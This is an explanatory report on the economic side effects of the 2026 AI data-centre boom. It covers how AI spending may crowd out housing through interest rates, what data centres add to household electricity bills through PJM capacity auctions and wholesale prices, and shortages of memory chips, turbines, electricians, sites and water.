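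If the Fed raises rates because memory chips have become expensive, housebuilders pay more to borrow even when the world has plenty of savings. Housing and commercial property would have to shrink to offset inflation they did little to cause. Jonathan Pingle of the bank UBS says in Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle* that the Fed almost needs "two interest rates", one for the AI boom and another for the rest of the economy.

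Warsh, the Fed's chairman, is more optimistic. He thinks AI will eventually let the economy grow faster without inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. He also said in October that growth was spreading beyond AI. If so, other industries are finding the money and workers to expand, and crowding out is weaker than Krugman believes.

Gains in AI shares may both help and hurt housing. Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, told Marketplace (*The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem*, 2026) that people who have become rich from AI shares may be more likely to buy houses. But they may also consume more and save less, which leaves less money for others to invest.

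### Other reasons for the decline

The 2026 surge in interest rates came too late to explain most of the fall in construction. Rattner's comparison ends in July 2026, and Krugman notes that rates rose especially quickly in September. Borrowing was already expensive when the comparison began, with mortgage rates averaging about 6.7 per cent in 2024, which probably discouraged some builders. But the Fed had raised its main rate above 5 per cent in 2023 to fight inflation, before AI spending took off. Mortgage rates had fallen to about 6 per cent by the start of the Iran war, although they might have fallen further without AI.

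Other causes were already holding back investment outside AI. Many offices have stood partly empty since people began working from home during the pandemic, so developers have little reason to build more. Tariffs make imported materials more expensive, and DePillis reported in August 2025 that companies were putting off decisions because the tariffs were unpredictable. Immigration enforcement has removed some of the people who build houses and frightened others away from work. It may also reduce the number of people who need a home.

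Federal deficits are harder to separate from AI because both raise interest rates in the same way. The Congressional Budget Office's projection of government debt ten years ahead rose by about 20 per cent of GDP in the first half of this decade, according to Christensen and Rudebusch. In Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*, the investment research firm Yardeni Research also attributes the scarcity of savings to the retirement of the baby boomers and tighter immigration policy. These causes can reinforce one another. The country could have financed an AI boom easily in 1999, when it had a budget surplus, but a boom may do more damage when the government is borrowing heavily.

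AI was therefore probably a minor cause of the fall in construction up to the summer of 2026, and the end of the factory boom was probably a larger one. AI's influence may have grown since, because hyperscalers have borrowed more and the Fed has started raising rates. Housebuilders usually take months to react to higher mortgage rates, so the construction figures for 2027 will be a better test of Krugman's claim than the figures he used.

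### What data would separate the explanations

Each cause should leave a different pattern in prices, places and types of building.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it was important |
|---|---|
| AI companies' demand for money | Interest rates jump when hyperscalers announce higher spending, and corporate bonds pay more relative to government bonds |
| AI companies' demand for workers and materials | Other construction falls most near new data centres, while local building wages rise |
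| Federal deficits | Interest rates jump on budget news, and government bonds pay more relative to corporate bonds |
| Tariffs | Investment falls most in industries that rely on imported materials and machinery, starting in early 2025 |
| Immigration enforcement | Housebuilding falls and wages rise most where builders employed many undocumented workers |
| End of factory subsidies | The decline is concentrated in subsidised industries and follows the completion of their projects |
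| Empty offices | The decline is concentrated in offices, especially in cities where many people work from home |

The most useful next step would be to repeat Christensen and Rudebusch's test with data from 2026, using earnings calls and large bond sales instead of model releases. Researchers would have to separate the effect of news about a company's spending plans from the effect of news about its profits, since good news about profits can raise interest rates even when spending plans don't change.

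Comparing counties with and without data centres could help show whether the centres take workers and materials from other construction, but not whether they displace it by raising interest rates. Housebuilders face the same mortgage-market rates in both groups of counties, so the comparison would not reveal housing lost to higher rates nationwide. Data-centre developers also choose growing places with spare land and power, where other construction might have boomed anyway. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing counties that won a data centre with those that narrowly lost one.

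Comparing countries has a similar weakness. If housebuilding fell just as much in rich countries with few data centres, local competition for workers could not be the main reason for the fall. But savings move across borders, so AI investment in America could raise interest rates and slow housebuilding in those countries too.

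## Do households pay for data centres' electricity?

Higher electricity prices affect almost every household, while higher interest rates mainly hurt borrowers. T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle* reports that American residential power prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it from 2019 to 2024. It summarises a Columbia University review, written with support from Google.org, that attributes the increase mainly to ageing equipment, protection against extreme weather and fuel prices. Data centres have raised some parts of the bill in some regions but can lower others, which is one reason studies differ on whether data centres have made households pay more overall.

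### The parts of a bill

A household pays for energy, capacity and wires. Energy is the electricity itself. Grid operators run the cheapest power stations first, so a data centre that draws power day and night means more expensive ones run for more hours, and everyone who buys on the wholesale market pays the higher price. The capacity charge pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. A data centre adds to the peak, so the grid needs more power stations on standby.

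The wires part of a household's bill covers the high-voltage transmission lines and the local network that reaches each home. A data centre may need a new line or substation, and other customers often share the cost. But the data centre also helps pay for existing lines, so this part of the bill can go up or down.

In the region run by PJM, the largest American grid operator, Utility Dive reported that capacity made up about 16 per cent of wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5 per cent the year before. Transmission made up 22 per cent, and most of the rest was energy. Households also pay for the local network, so a big jump in the capacity price raises the whole bill by a much smaller percentage.

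### What data centres can afford to pay

If a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, it brings in about $1.43 per kilowatt-hour. The owner is better off leaving it on unless electricity costs more than that. Other customers pay far less than $1.43. In 2024, average retail prices ranged from under 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in North Dakota to more than 27 cents in California, according to *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025).

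Rental prices change quickly, but construction costs lead to a similar conclusion. The computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs over $900 million a year, or about 53 cents for every kilowatt-hour the campus uses. If power costs 6 cents, the operator has to earn at least 59 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its chips and electricity. An operator earning that much would keep running chips it already owns at any power price below 59 cents. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet can build somewhere else, so high power prices in one region probably affect where new data centres go more than how much electricity existing ones use.

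Most households don't bid against data centres directly, because they pay a tariff that regulators approve. But that tariff eventually reflects wholesale prices, which rise further when the largest new buyers barely cut their use as prices go up.

### How PJM buys capacity

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, and it buys capacity in advance through an auction. It first forecasts the highest demand in a year starting in June, including demand from the large new customers that utilities expect. Then it adds a reserve, so that the region should run short of power only about once in ten years. Owners of power stations offer capacity at a price, and some customers offer to cut their use at peak times. PJM counts only what each plant is likely to deliver when the grid is under most strain, which may be well below its maximum output.

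PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, and every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay these costs and pass them on. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which New Jersey's government published, lists the prices from the last five auctions.

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day |
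|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) |

After the first jump in price, PJM worked with state governors and the federal energy regulator to set a cap and a floor, and the price has reached the cap in every auction since. The July 2026 auction secured 138,318 megawatts for 2028/29 at a total price of $16.4 billion, according to PJM (2026). That was 6,831 megawatts less than PJM needed to meet its reliability standard. The previous auction had fallen 6,517 megawatts short, which was the first shortfall for the whole region. PJM may still be able to supply everyone, but it will have thinner reserves and a greater risk of blackouts. Because the cap stops the price from rising further, extra demand affects customers partly by making their electricity supply less reliable.

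The high prices have attracted little new supply so far. New and upgraded plants provided only 525 megawatts of the capacity in the July auction, less than half a per cent. Nearly all the money will go to existing plants, so much of the increase is a transfer from customers to the plants' owners. The extra money also pays some owners to keep old plants open, and it should encourage developers to build new ones once they can get turbines and grid connections. The cap and floor also apply to the next auction, which PJM scheduled for December 2026 and which covers 2029/30.

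### How much of the capacity cost comes from data centres?

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, recalculates each auction with existing and planned data centres removed from the forecast of peak demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes the resulting difference in power stations' earnings to data centres. The company's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that the difference was $6.3 billion in the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, it was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent.

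A fairly small share of demand can account for so much of the cost because the highest price accepted applies to every megawatt. As an invented example, suppose a grid needs 110 megawatts, and power stations offer the first 100 for up to $100 each per day and the last 10 for $300. Every megawatt then costs $300, for a total of $33,000 a day. Without a 10-megawatt data centre, the price would be $100 and the total $10,000. The data centre therefore adds $23,000 a day but pays only $3,000 of it. Other customers pay the remaining $20,000.

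Households pay only part of the $29.4 billion. Data centres pay some of it for their own capacity, and shops and factories pay some too. Suppliers that own power stations or have signed long-term contracts also avoid some of the auction price.

Even without data centres, the four auctions would have cost $34.2 billion, or about $8.6 billion each. Earlier auctions cost between $2.2 billion and $3.9 billion, according to *PJM Once Again Failed to Acquire the Capacity It Says It Needs*. Something else must therefore also have raised prices, such as the closure of old plants or stricter rules about how much capacity each plant can provide.

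The monitor also assumes that power stations would have made the same offers without data centres. That is reasonable for a single auction, but over several years lower prices would have led more old plants to close, which would have pushed the price back up somewhat. But the price cap hides part of data centres' effect by limiting how far they can raise the price. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $9.9 billion in the December 2025 auction and $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive.

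Much of the dispute is about data centres that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for centres that had not been built. If those centres never open, customers will still have to pay for the capacity and will not get a refund, though they will have a more reliable grid than they needed.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's household customers, argued that the forecasts were far too high. Utilities in PJM's region expected 32 gigawatts of new data-centre demand by 2028, about as much as other forecasters expected for the whole country. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would cost $960 billion, about two and a half times what the five largest spenders invested worldwide in 2025. That was a strong objection in October 2025, but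 their spending has roughly doubled since, so money is now less of an obstacle. PJM's region would still have to attract a very large share of the world's data centres, though it serves only about a fifth of Americans.

Capacity for a family that uses 3 kilowatts when grid demand peaks costs roughly $2.60 a month at the 2024/25 price and $30 at the 2026/27 price. At the monitor's average of 46 per cent, data centres would account for nearly $14 of the $30. What the family pays depends on its supplier's contracts and on how state regulators divide costs between homes and businesses. The July auction will add little to its bill, because the price was already at about this level.

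### Energy prices and new wires

Data centres also raise the price of energy when they bring more expensive power stations into use. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated American wholesale markets with and without the data centres of the past five years. Generating costs were 5 to 15 per cent higher with the data centres, depending on how heavily they used their connections, as Klement explains in *From data centres to higher electricity prices*. The increase would reach 20 to 60 per cent by the end of 2028 if companies built everything they have planned, but Klement doubts that they will.

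In Texas, which has no capacity auction, higher wholesale electricity prices would account for most of what data centres add to household bills. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if developers built 371 announced projects with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, residential customers would pay another 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices would account for 68 per cent of the increase and transmission for the rest.

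Building new gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. If data centres did not help pay for transmission, it would rise to 1.87 cents. The estimate is probably high, because 38.9 gigawatts is almost a third of the growth in data-centre capacity the IEA expects worldwide by 2030.

A Cornell University study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026 examined how data centres had already affected wholesale electricity prices on four American grids. They had raised prices by almost 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by nearly 17 per cent around Dallas, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. The study found no clear increase in New York, where companies have built fewer data centres.

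The study also compared what customers paid for new grid infrastructure with the costs they caused. Data centres caused $8.25 billion of costs in 2025 but paid only $3.12 billion, as Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Utilities often divide these costs according to past electricity use, and a data centre that has not opened yet has no past use.

But other customers also paid too little. By the study's figures, households caused just under $3.5 billion of the costs and paid more than $16 billion, a gap of about $12.5 billion. Even if data centres had paid the $5.13 billion they left unpaid and all of it had gone to households, households would still have paid about $7 billion more than the costs they caused.

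Data centres could avoid much of the need for new equipment by using less power during 22 hours of peak demand a year, according to the Cornell study. Switching off Van Nieuwerburgh's campus for 22 hours would cost about $2.6 million at 59 cents per kilowatt-hour. The campus's capacity charge alone would be about $24 million a year at PJM's July price, so an operator would save money if switching off exempted it from more than about 11% of that charge. PJM is developing rules that would let large new customers connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to be flexible.

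### How a new customer can lower the price

A large new customer spreads a grid's fixed costs over more sales, but it may also add costs. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a data centre buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year. If it needs $50 million of new equipment a year, the average falls to about 9.5 cents. If it needs $200 million, the average rises to about 10.9 cents. The average price falls when the extra cost per extra kilowatt-hour is lower than the existing average.

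Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with the consulting firm Brattle, found that falling prices were the more common result of growing electricity sales between 2019 and 2024. They compared 48 states, adjusting for factors such as rooftop solar, renewable-energy rules and exposure to gas prices. A state whose electricity sales grew by 10 per cent more than another's saw its average price fall by about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour relative to the other state's, after inflation.

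Individual states fit the pattern. Osaka reports in *There's a reason electricity prices are rising. And it's not data centers* that demand grew by almost 40 per cent in North Dakota, partly because of data centres, while the price fell by about 3 cents. Virginia's demand grew by 14 per cent and its price fell by 1 cent. In California, demand fell slightly and the price rose by more than 6 cents, but mainly because of the cost of preventing wildfires and insuring against them.

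This evidence is weaker for households than for customers in general. When Wiser and colleagues looked only at residential prices, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that utilities' methods of dividing costs have tended to favour large business customers. The study covers growth in demand from any source, not only data centres, and its data end in 2024, before the high prices from PJM's capacity auctions took effect. Wiser and colleagues cite those auctions as proof that sudden growth in demand can raise prices.

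### Studies of data centres themselves

Developers may choose places where electricity is already cheap, so a simple comparison of prices could make data centres look better for customers than they are. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using the US government's 1947 plan for interstate highways. The plan helps predict where data centres were built, presumably because fibre-optic cables often follow major roads, but today's electricity prices cannot have influenced it. They found that doubling a state's data-centre capacity reduced residential prices by 3.5 per cent.

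The average customer lived in a state where data-centre capacity grew by about 160 per cent from 2019 to 2024, according to EPRI's summary of the study. By the study's estimate, that growth would have made residential electricity about 5 per cent cheaper than without it. EPRI is a research institute that electricity companies help to fund.

The highway method works only if the old highway plan affects electricity prices solely through data centres. Highways also attracted factories and offices, which help pay for the grid too, so some of the benefit may come from them. Comparing states also misses costs they share. When a data centre in Virginia raises PJM's capacity price, customers in New Jersey pay it too, so the increase doesn't show up as a difference between the two states. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states, but their data end in 2024, just before these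 shared costs jumped.

A working paper by Rana, Kaps and Netessine, at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, finds that data centres raised electricity prices. It covers 385 data centres and 42 utilities, and its data include 2025. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports that new centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to average residential prices and $5.40 to industrial ones. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month, about 4 per cent of the total rise in residential prices over the period.

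Rana, Kaps and Netessine found no clear effect from data centres owned by the big technology companies. The increases came from centres that rent space to other businesses. Households also paid less of the cost where utilities were used to serving large industrial customers and already made fuller use of their infrastructure. These differences suggest that contracts and planning matter, but the paper is preliminary and covers only 42 of the country's utilities.

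### How both findings can be right

Data centres can lower a household's charge for wires while raising its charge for energy and capacity. Suppose a household pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, made up of 7 cents for energy and capacity and 8 cents for wires. Data centres then increase total electricity sales by 10 per cent without needing new wires. If they pay the same rate for wires as everyone else, the household's charge for wires falls to about 7.3 cents. The household pays more overall only if the price of energy and capacity rises by more than about 10 per cent.

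However, large data centres usually connect to high-voltage lines and may pay little or nothing for the local network. If they contribute to only half of the cost of wires, the household saves half as much, and a 5 per cent increase in the price of energy and capacity would cancel the saving.

The outcome therefore depends on supply elasticity. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent increase in demand raised the price by less than 8 per cent when suppliers had a few years to build, and by about 25 per cent when they did not. The household is better off in the first case if data centres pay their full share for wires, but worse off in the second even if they do.

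Up to 2024, many states had spare generating capacity and utilities were spending heavily to repair and replace old wires, so new customers could easily lower the average price. PJM has since run short of capacity, and its capacity auction raises the price for everyone when demand grows. Households there have therefore very probably paid more because of data centres since June 2025, when the first of the high capacity prices took effect. It is much less clear that Americans as a whole paid more before then.

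Nationally, electricity may become more expensive before new supply arrives. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the AI build-out will raise electricity costs by 6 per cent between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3 per cent by 2028. Over a longer period, data centres could lower costs if they pay for the equipment they need and power stations become cheap to build. Wiser (2025) concludes in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* that the effect "could go either way".

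### Which households pay most

The same increase in bills takes a larger share of a small income. An extra $14 a month, the rough figure for PJM's capacity price, costs a family about $165 a year. That is about 0.5% of a $30,000 income and 0.05% of a $300,000 income. Richer families often use more electricity, but seldom ten times as much.

The Cornell researchers found that rural and lower-income households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. According to Kantra, the share of households spending more than 6 per cent of their income on energy rose 76 per cent more in rural areas than in cities. CBS News describes the 76 per cent as a difference in how much energy costs rose, which would be a different finding. Either way, rural families paid more. Most data centres are near cities, but utilities spread the costs over large regions.

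Households in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio also help pay for grid upgrades that serve data centres in Virginia, while Virginia's counties collect the property taxes. The study estimates that each gigawatt of data-centre capacity supports about 15,000 jobs, but many of the people who pay for the upgrades live too far away to take those jobs. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest cost increases and some of the lowest use of generative AI, so many of their residents are paying more but getting little of the benefit that Smith expects AI's users to receive.

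## How quickly can chips, equipment, workers, land and water be supplied?

Capacity became expensive in PJM's region largely because developers could not build power stations as fast as demand grew. Memory chips, turbines, electricians, industrial land and water can also run short when demand grows faster than supply. How long each shortage lasts depends on how long it takes to add supply, which ranges from months for a used turbine to a decade or more for a new type of reactor.

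### Why time matters so much

With S and D again standing for the elasticities of supply and demand, the rule behind the earlier electricity example is:

percentage rise in price ≈ percentage rise in demand ÷ (S + D)

Suppose demand rises by 10 per cent. In the first months S might be 0.1 and D might be 0.2. The price then rises by 10/0.3, or about 33 per cent. Suppliers produce 3.3 per cent more, and buyers cut back by 6.7 per cent. After several years suppliers have built factories and buyers have found substitutes, so S might be 2 and D might be 0.5. The price is then 4 per cent above its old level. Suppliers produce 8 per cent more, and buyers cut back by 2 per cent.

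### Memory chips

The most severe shortage today is in DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. Some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year ago, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that DRAM makers' revenue rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level and the elasticity of supply was below 0.03. Part of the price increase reflects a shift to more expensive kinds of memory, so like-for-like prices would have risen less.

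AI processors need to move data very quickly, so their makers pair them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. The same companies make HBM and ordinary memory from the same kind of silicon wafers, but HBM needs more silicon per gigabyte. Suppose a wafer yields either 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory at $3 each or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM at $12 each. The wafer earns $9,000 as ordinary memory and $12,000 as HBM, so if processing costs are equal, the factory switches to HBM. Each extra gigabyte of HBM removes three gigabytes of ordinary memory from the market. Factories stop switching only when ordinary memory reaches $4 per gigabyte, which is a third more than phone makers paid before.

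Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by June the shortage had spread from HBM to almost every type of memory. Even the contract price of DDR4, an older kind of DRAM, rose 24 per cent between August and October, slightly more than that of its successor, according to Barclays figures in Financiarul's *Memoria DDR4 s-a scumpit cu 24% în contracte*.

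Apple has added $100 to $500 to the price of its laptops and $100 to its top iPhones. Microsoft's Xbox costs 33 per cent more than a year ago and Amazon's Echo Dot speaker 60 per cent more. An increase of about $30 is large for a $50 speaker, so people who buy cheap electronics face some of the largest percentage increases. Other manufacturers have cut specifications. Motorola halved the storage in its newest Edge phone and charged $50 more for it.

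Higher memory prices affect cars less. If a $40,000 car contains $100 of memory, a tenfold increase in the memory price adds about 2 per cent to the car's cost. Not getting the chips at all is a greater danger for a carmaker. There is little evidence yet that carmakers have lost production, though Elon Musk said at one point that Tesla had halved the memory in its AI5 chips. He later announced a higher figure.

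Memory makers expect new factories to open in 2028, and Counterpoint forecasts that DRAM capacity will be 50 per cent higher that year than in 2026. The bank Citi expects the DRAM shortage to be at its worst in late 2027, when demand would exceed supply by 13.9 per cent. SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, expects shortages through 2030, though it has an interest in customers believing this because it is asking them to sign contracts of up to five years.

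Those contracts may require a buyer to prepay 25 to 30 per cent of the cost, or to help pay for a new factory. That makes it safer for memory makers to expand. But SK Hynix has already sold its output through 2029, and a small electronics firm can't easily pay years in advance. Small firms may therefore struggle to buy memory even when total production is growing quickly.

### Gas turbines and transformers

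Most new gas power stations need a turbine from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts and lead times of at least three years (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

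The wait for a gas turbine is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output. Buyers worldwide now order more than 100 gigawatts of turbines a year, but factories can make only 60 to 70, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. Each year of orders at that pace adds at least 30 gigawatts to the backlog, or about six months of waiting at present output. Wood Mackenzie puts the average wait in the United States at six years, up from about two in 2021.

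Estimates of the price increase vary. Bobby Noble of EPRI, the electricity research institute, wrote in March that average prices had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. But an executive at Mitsubishi's American business put the rise in contract prices at about 20 per cent and blamed labour, materials and interest rates, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*.

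AI is only one source of demand for gas turbines. Data-centre operators make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, though utilities also buy turbines to serve data centres. Other buyers are replacing old power stations or supplying factories that have switched to electricity. Many turbines from around 2000 also need major repairs, which require parts from the same suppliers as new turbines.

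Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding. Mitsubishi plans to double its 2024 capacity for large turbines by 2030, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect world capacity to reach 87 gigawatts a year by 2028 and 111 by 2030, when they expect demand of 129. If they are right, the backlog would still be growing by 18 gigawatts a year in 2030, adding about two months to the wait each year. In February, however, Wood Mackenzie predicted that lead times would start to fall by 2027.

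Some data-centre developers are avoiding the queue. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, has ordered 13 turbines based on aircraft engines, with a total capacity of 650 megawatts. Others buy used turbines. One pair of 14.5-megawatt turbines sold for $12.5 million, when new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. But there are too few used turbines to shorten the queue much.

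Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also slow to arrive. The construction newsletter Bricks & Bytes reports waits of 80 to 120 weeks, and longer for the largest units. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50 per cent by 2030, or about 10 per cent a year. New housing estates and factories need transformers too, so long waits can delay construction unrelated to AI.

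Long waits also encourage customers to order early. Ellison (2026) reports in *Ohio Factories Ride Data Center Boom as Shoppers Pull Back* that manufacturers told the Cleveland Fed some customers were ordering early to secure microchips and electrical components. If a buyer places the same order with two suppliers and later cancels one, the backlog will have overstated demand for equipment.

### Electricians and other building workers

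The Richmond Fed, whose district includes Virginia's large cluster of data centres, surveyed local firms about the construction boom. Fewer than a third reported any involvement (*Regional Matters*, 2026). Those that were involved reported faster growth in costs, prices and wages than other firms, and expected to add more staff. Data centres may not have caused all of this, since firms that are already growing may be more likely to win the work.

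Individual cases show the competition for workers more directly. The Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026), which includes the Richmond Fed's interviews with businesses, describes a Maryland construction company that raised pay by 35 per cent to keep its workers. Wage growth in the Richmond Fed's district was moderate outside hard-to-fill jobs. In Abilene, Texas, a homebuilder told The Texas Tribune that his electrician had lost two lead workers and several helpers to a data centre that offered double the pay. Axios (2026) reports that oilfield services companies in the Dallas Fed's district are also losing skilled workers to AI and power projects.

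Housebuilders find it hard to match these offers because they gain much less from finishing early. The computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs over $75 million a month, whether or not the building is ready. If 1,000 electricians each work 200 hours a month at $60 an hour, doubling their pay costs an extra $12 million a month. The developer could pay double for six months, an extra $72 million, and still save slightly more than that by opening one month earlier.

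The effect on costs is strongest near the projects. Building costs rose by more than 7 per cent in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with a national average of 3.9 per cent, according to Oxford Economics' *US data centre construction boom drives cost pressures*. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* finds no dramatic increase in construction wages nationally.

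Higher pay attracts workers. The number of unionised electricians around Washington, DC, has grown from 9,000 to 17,500 in recent years, according to a union official quoted in Mint. One new apprentice with a cybersecurity degree left an entry-level IT job because he feared AI would replace him. Employment in the trades that data centres need grew by an average of 22.1 per cent in the ten largest data-centre markets between 2020 and 2025, according to CoStar's *Data center development fuels soaring demand for skilled construction workers* (2026).

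Some of that growth came from workers moving from other places. An electrician who moves from Ohio to Virginia eases Virginia's shortage but worsens Ohio's. Training adds to the national total, but an electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so contractors expect the pressure to continue. The cost of building large American data centres rose 13 per cent in 2026, and a director at the project-management company Turner & Townsend expects another 6 to 10 per cent over the next year, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*.

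### The smelter that passed over Mississippi

The United States has plenty of land. If every megawatt of data-centre capacity needed an acre, 200 gigawatts would take up 200,000 acres, less than 0.01 per cent of the country. But developers compete for the much smaller number of sites with a large electricity connection. In Turner & Townsend's survey, 56 per cent of industry professionals called access to electricity a significant obstacle, and nearly a third said a connection typically took more than two years.

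Data centres' demand for electricity can affect other industries. Mississippi lost an aluminium smelter after a data centre near Vicksburg tied up the electricity. Mint doesn't name the smelter's owner, but the details match a $4 billion plant that Emirates Global Aluminium announced in Oklahoma. That plant would be the first new primary aluminium plant in the United States in 45 years, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Oklahoma Selected for Historic $4 Billion Investment from Emirates Global Aluminium*.

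Century Aluminum had won a federal grant of up to $500 million for a new smelter, and its chief executive was considering northern Kentucky. The company later chose Oklahoma, where it will build with a partner from the United Arab Emirates, and sold its idle smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, to the data-centre developer TeraWulf. E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* reports that TeraWulf wanted a site that already had a power contract and electrical equipment. The sale did not stop any production, but it ended the chance of restarting the smelter.

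Smelters lose these contests because they earn less from each unit of electricity. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $3,000 a tonne, a smelter earns about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, which also has to cover raw materials and staff. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has to earn 59 cents per kilowatt-hour just to cover its chips and power, so a developer that expects to earn that much can easily outbid a smelter.

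Even after the move to Oklahoma, the new plant had still not secured its electricity when Gallucci wrote *America's big new aluminum smelter is still waiting on a power deal* in 2026. Didi Caldwell, a consultant who helps heavy industry find sites, says data centres are also raising land prices in many places and "crowding out manufacturing".

### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. At an illustrative 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the world's data centres would have evaporated about 0.9 cubic kilometres in 2025. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming, so data centres' share would be around 0.02 per cent. Their share of the withdrawn water that evaporates instead of returning to rivers would be higher, but still tiny.

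A town can run short of water even when national totals are reassuring, because it can't use water from a wet region a thousand miles away. At the same rate, a 200-megawatt campus would use 8.6 million litres a day, about as much as 29,000 people use at home if each uses 300 litres. A large city could supply that, but in a dry town of 30,000 it would nearly double household demand. The need for cooling is also greatest in hot weather, when the town is most likely to be short of water. Utilities seldom raise the price of water enough to ration it, so officials may restrict garden watering or refuse new connections instead.

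Operators can avoid most of this water use by cooling with air, which uses more electricity. If air cooling raised the campus's electricity use by 10 per cent, it would cost about $10.5 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, or roughly 1 per cent of what the computing equipment costs. It would save about three million cubic metres of water, at a cost of around $3.30 per cubic metre. An operator that pays less than that for water will keep evaporating it unless a regulator intervenes. Where the grid is also short of power, saving water this way makes the power shortage worse.

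### New power plants that AI companies pay for

AI demand can also increase the supply of energy. To borrow money for a solar farm or reactor, a developer has to show lenders that it can sell the electricity, and a large technology company can promise to buy it for decades. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which allowed the reactor's owner, Constellation, to plan a restart. The reactor's 835 megawatts could power about four of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses.

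A contract with a plant that is already running adds much less new electricity. Meta's 2025 agreement to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois may prevent an early closure, but it mostly reassigns existing electricity. Google has agreed to buy power from new small reactors designed by Kairos Power, which won't provide much electricity until the 2030s.

Solar farms and batteries are faster to build, often within a year or two once they have a site and a grid connection. They can also become cheaper as factories gain experience. If costs fell by 20 per cent each time total production doubled, two doublings would make batteries 36 per cent cheaper for everyone, including households. AI companies would probably account for only a small part of that saving, because electric cars use far more batteries.

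If a data centre uses everything a new power plant generates, the plant keeps the data centre from worsening other customers' shortage but does not reduce that shortage. Other customers gain when the plant produces more than the data centre needs, or when it keeps running after the data centre has left.

### Will the shortages end in a glut?

Booms in the memory chip industry have long tended to end in gluts. When prices are high, every company builds factories, which open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics told The National that memory prices "could drop back quickly once supply adjusts".

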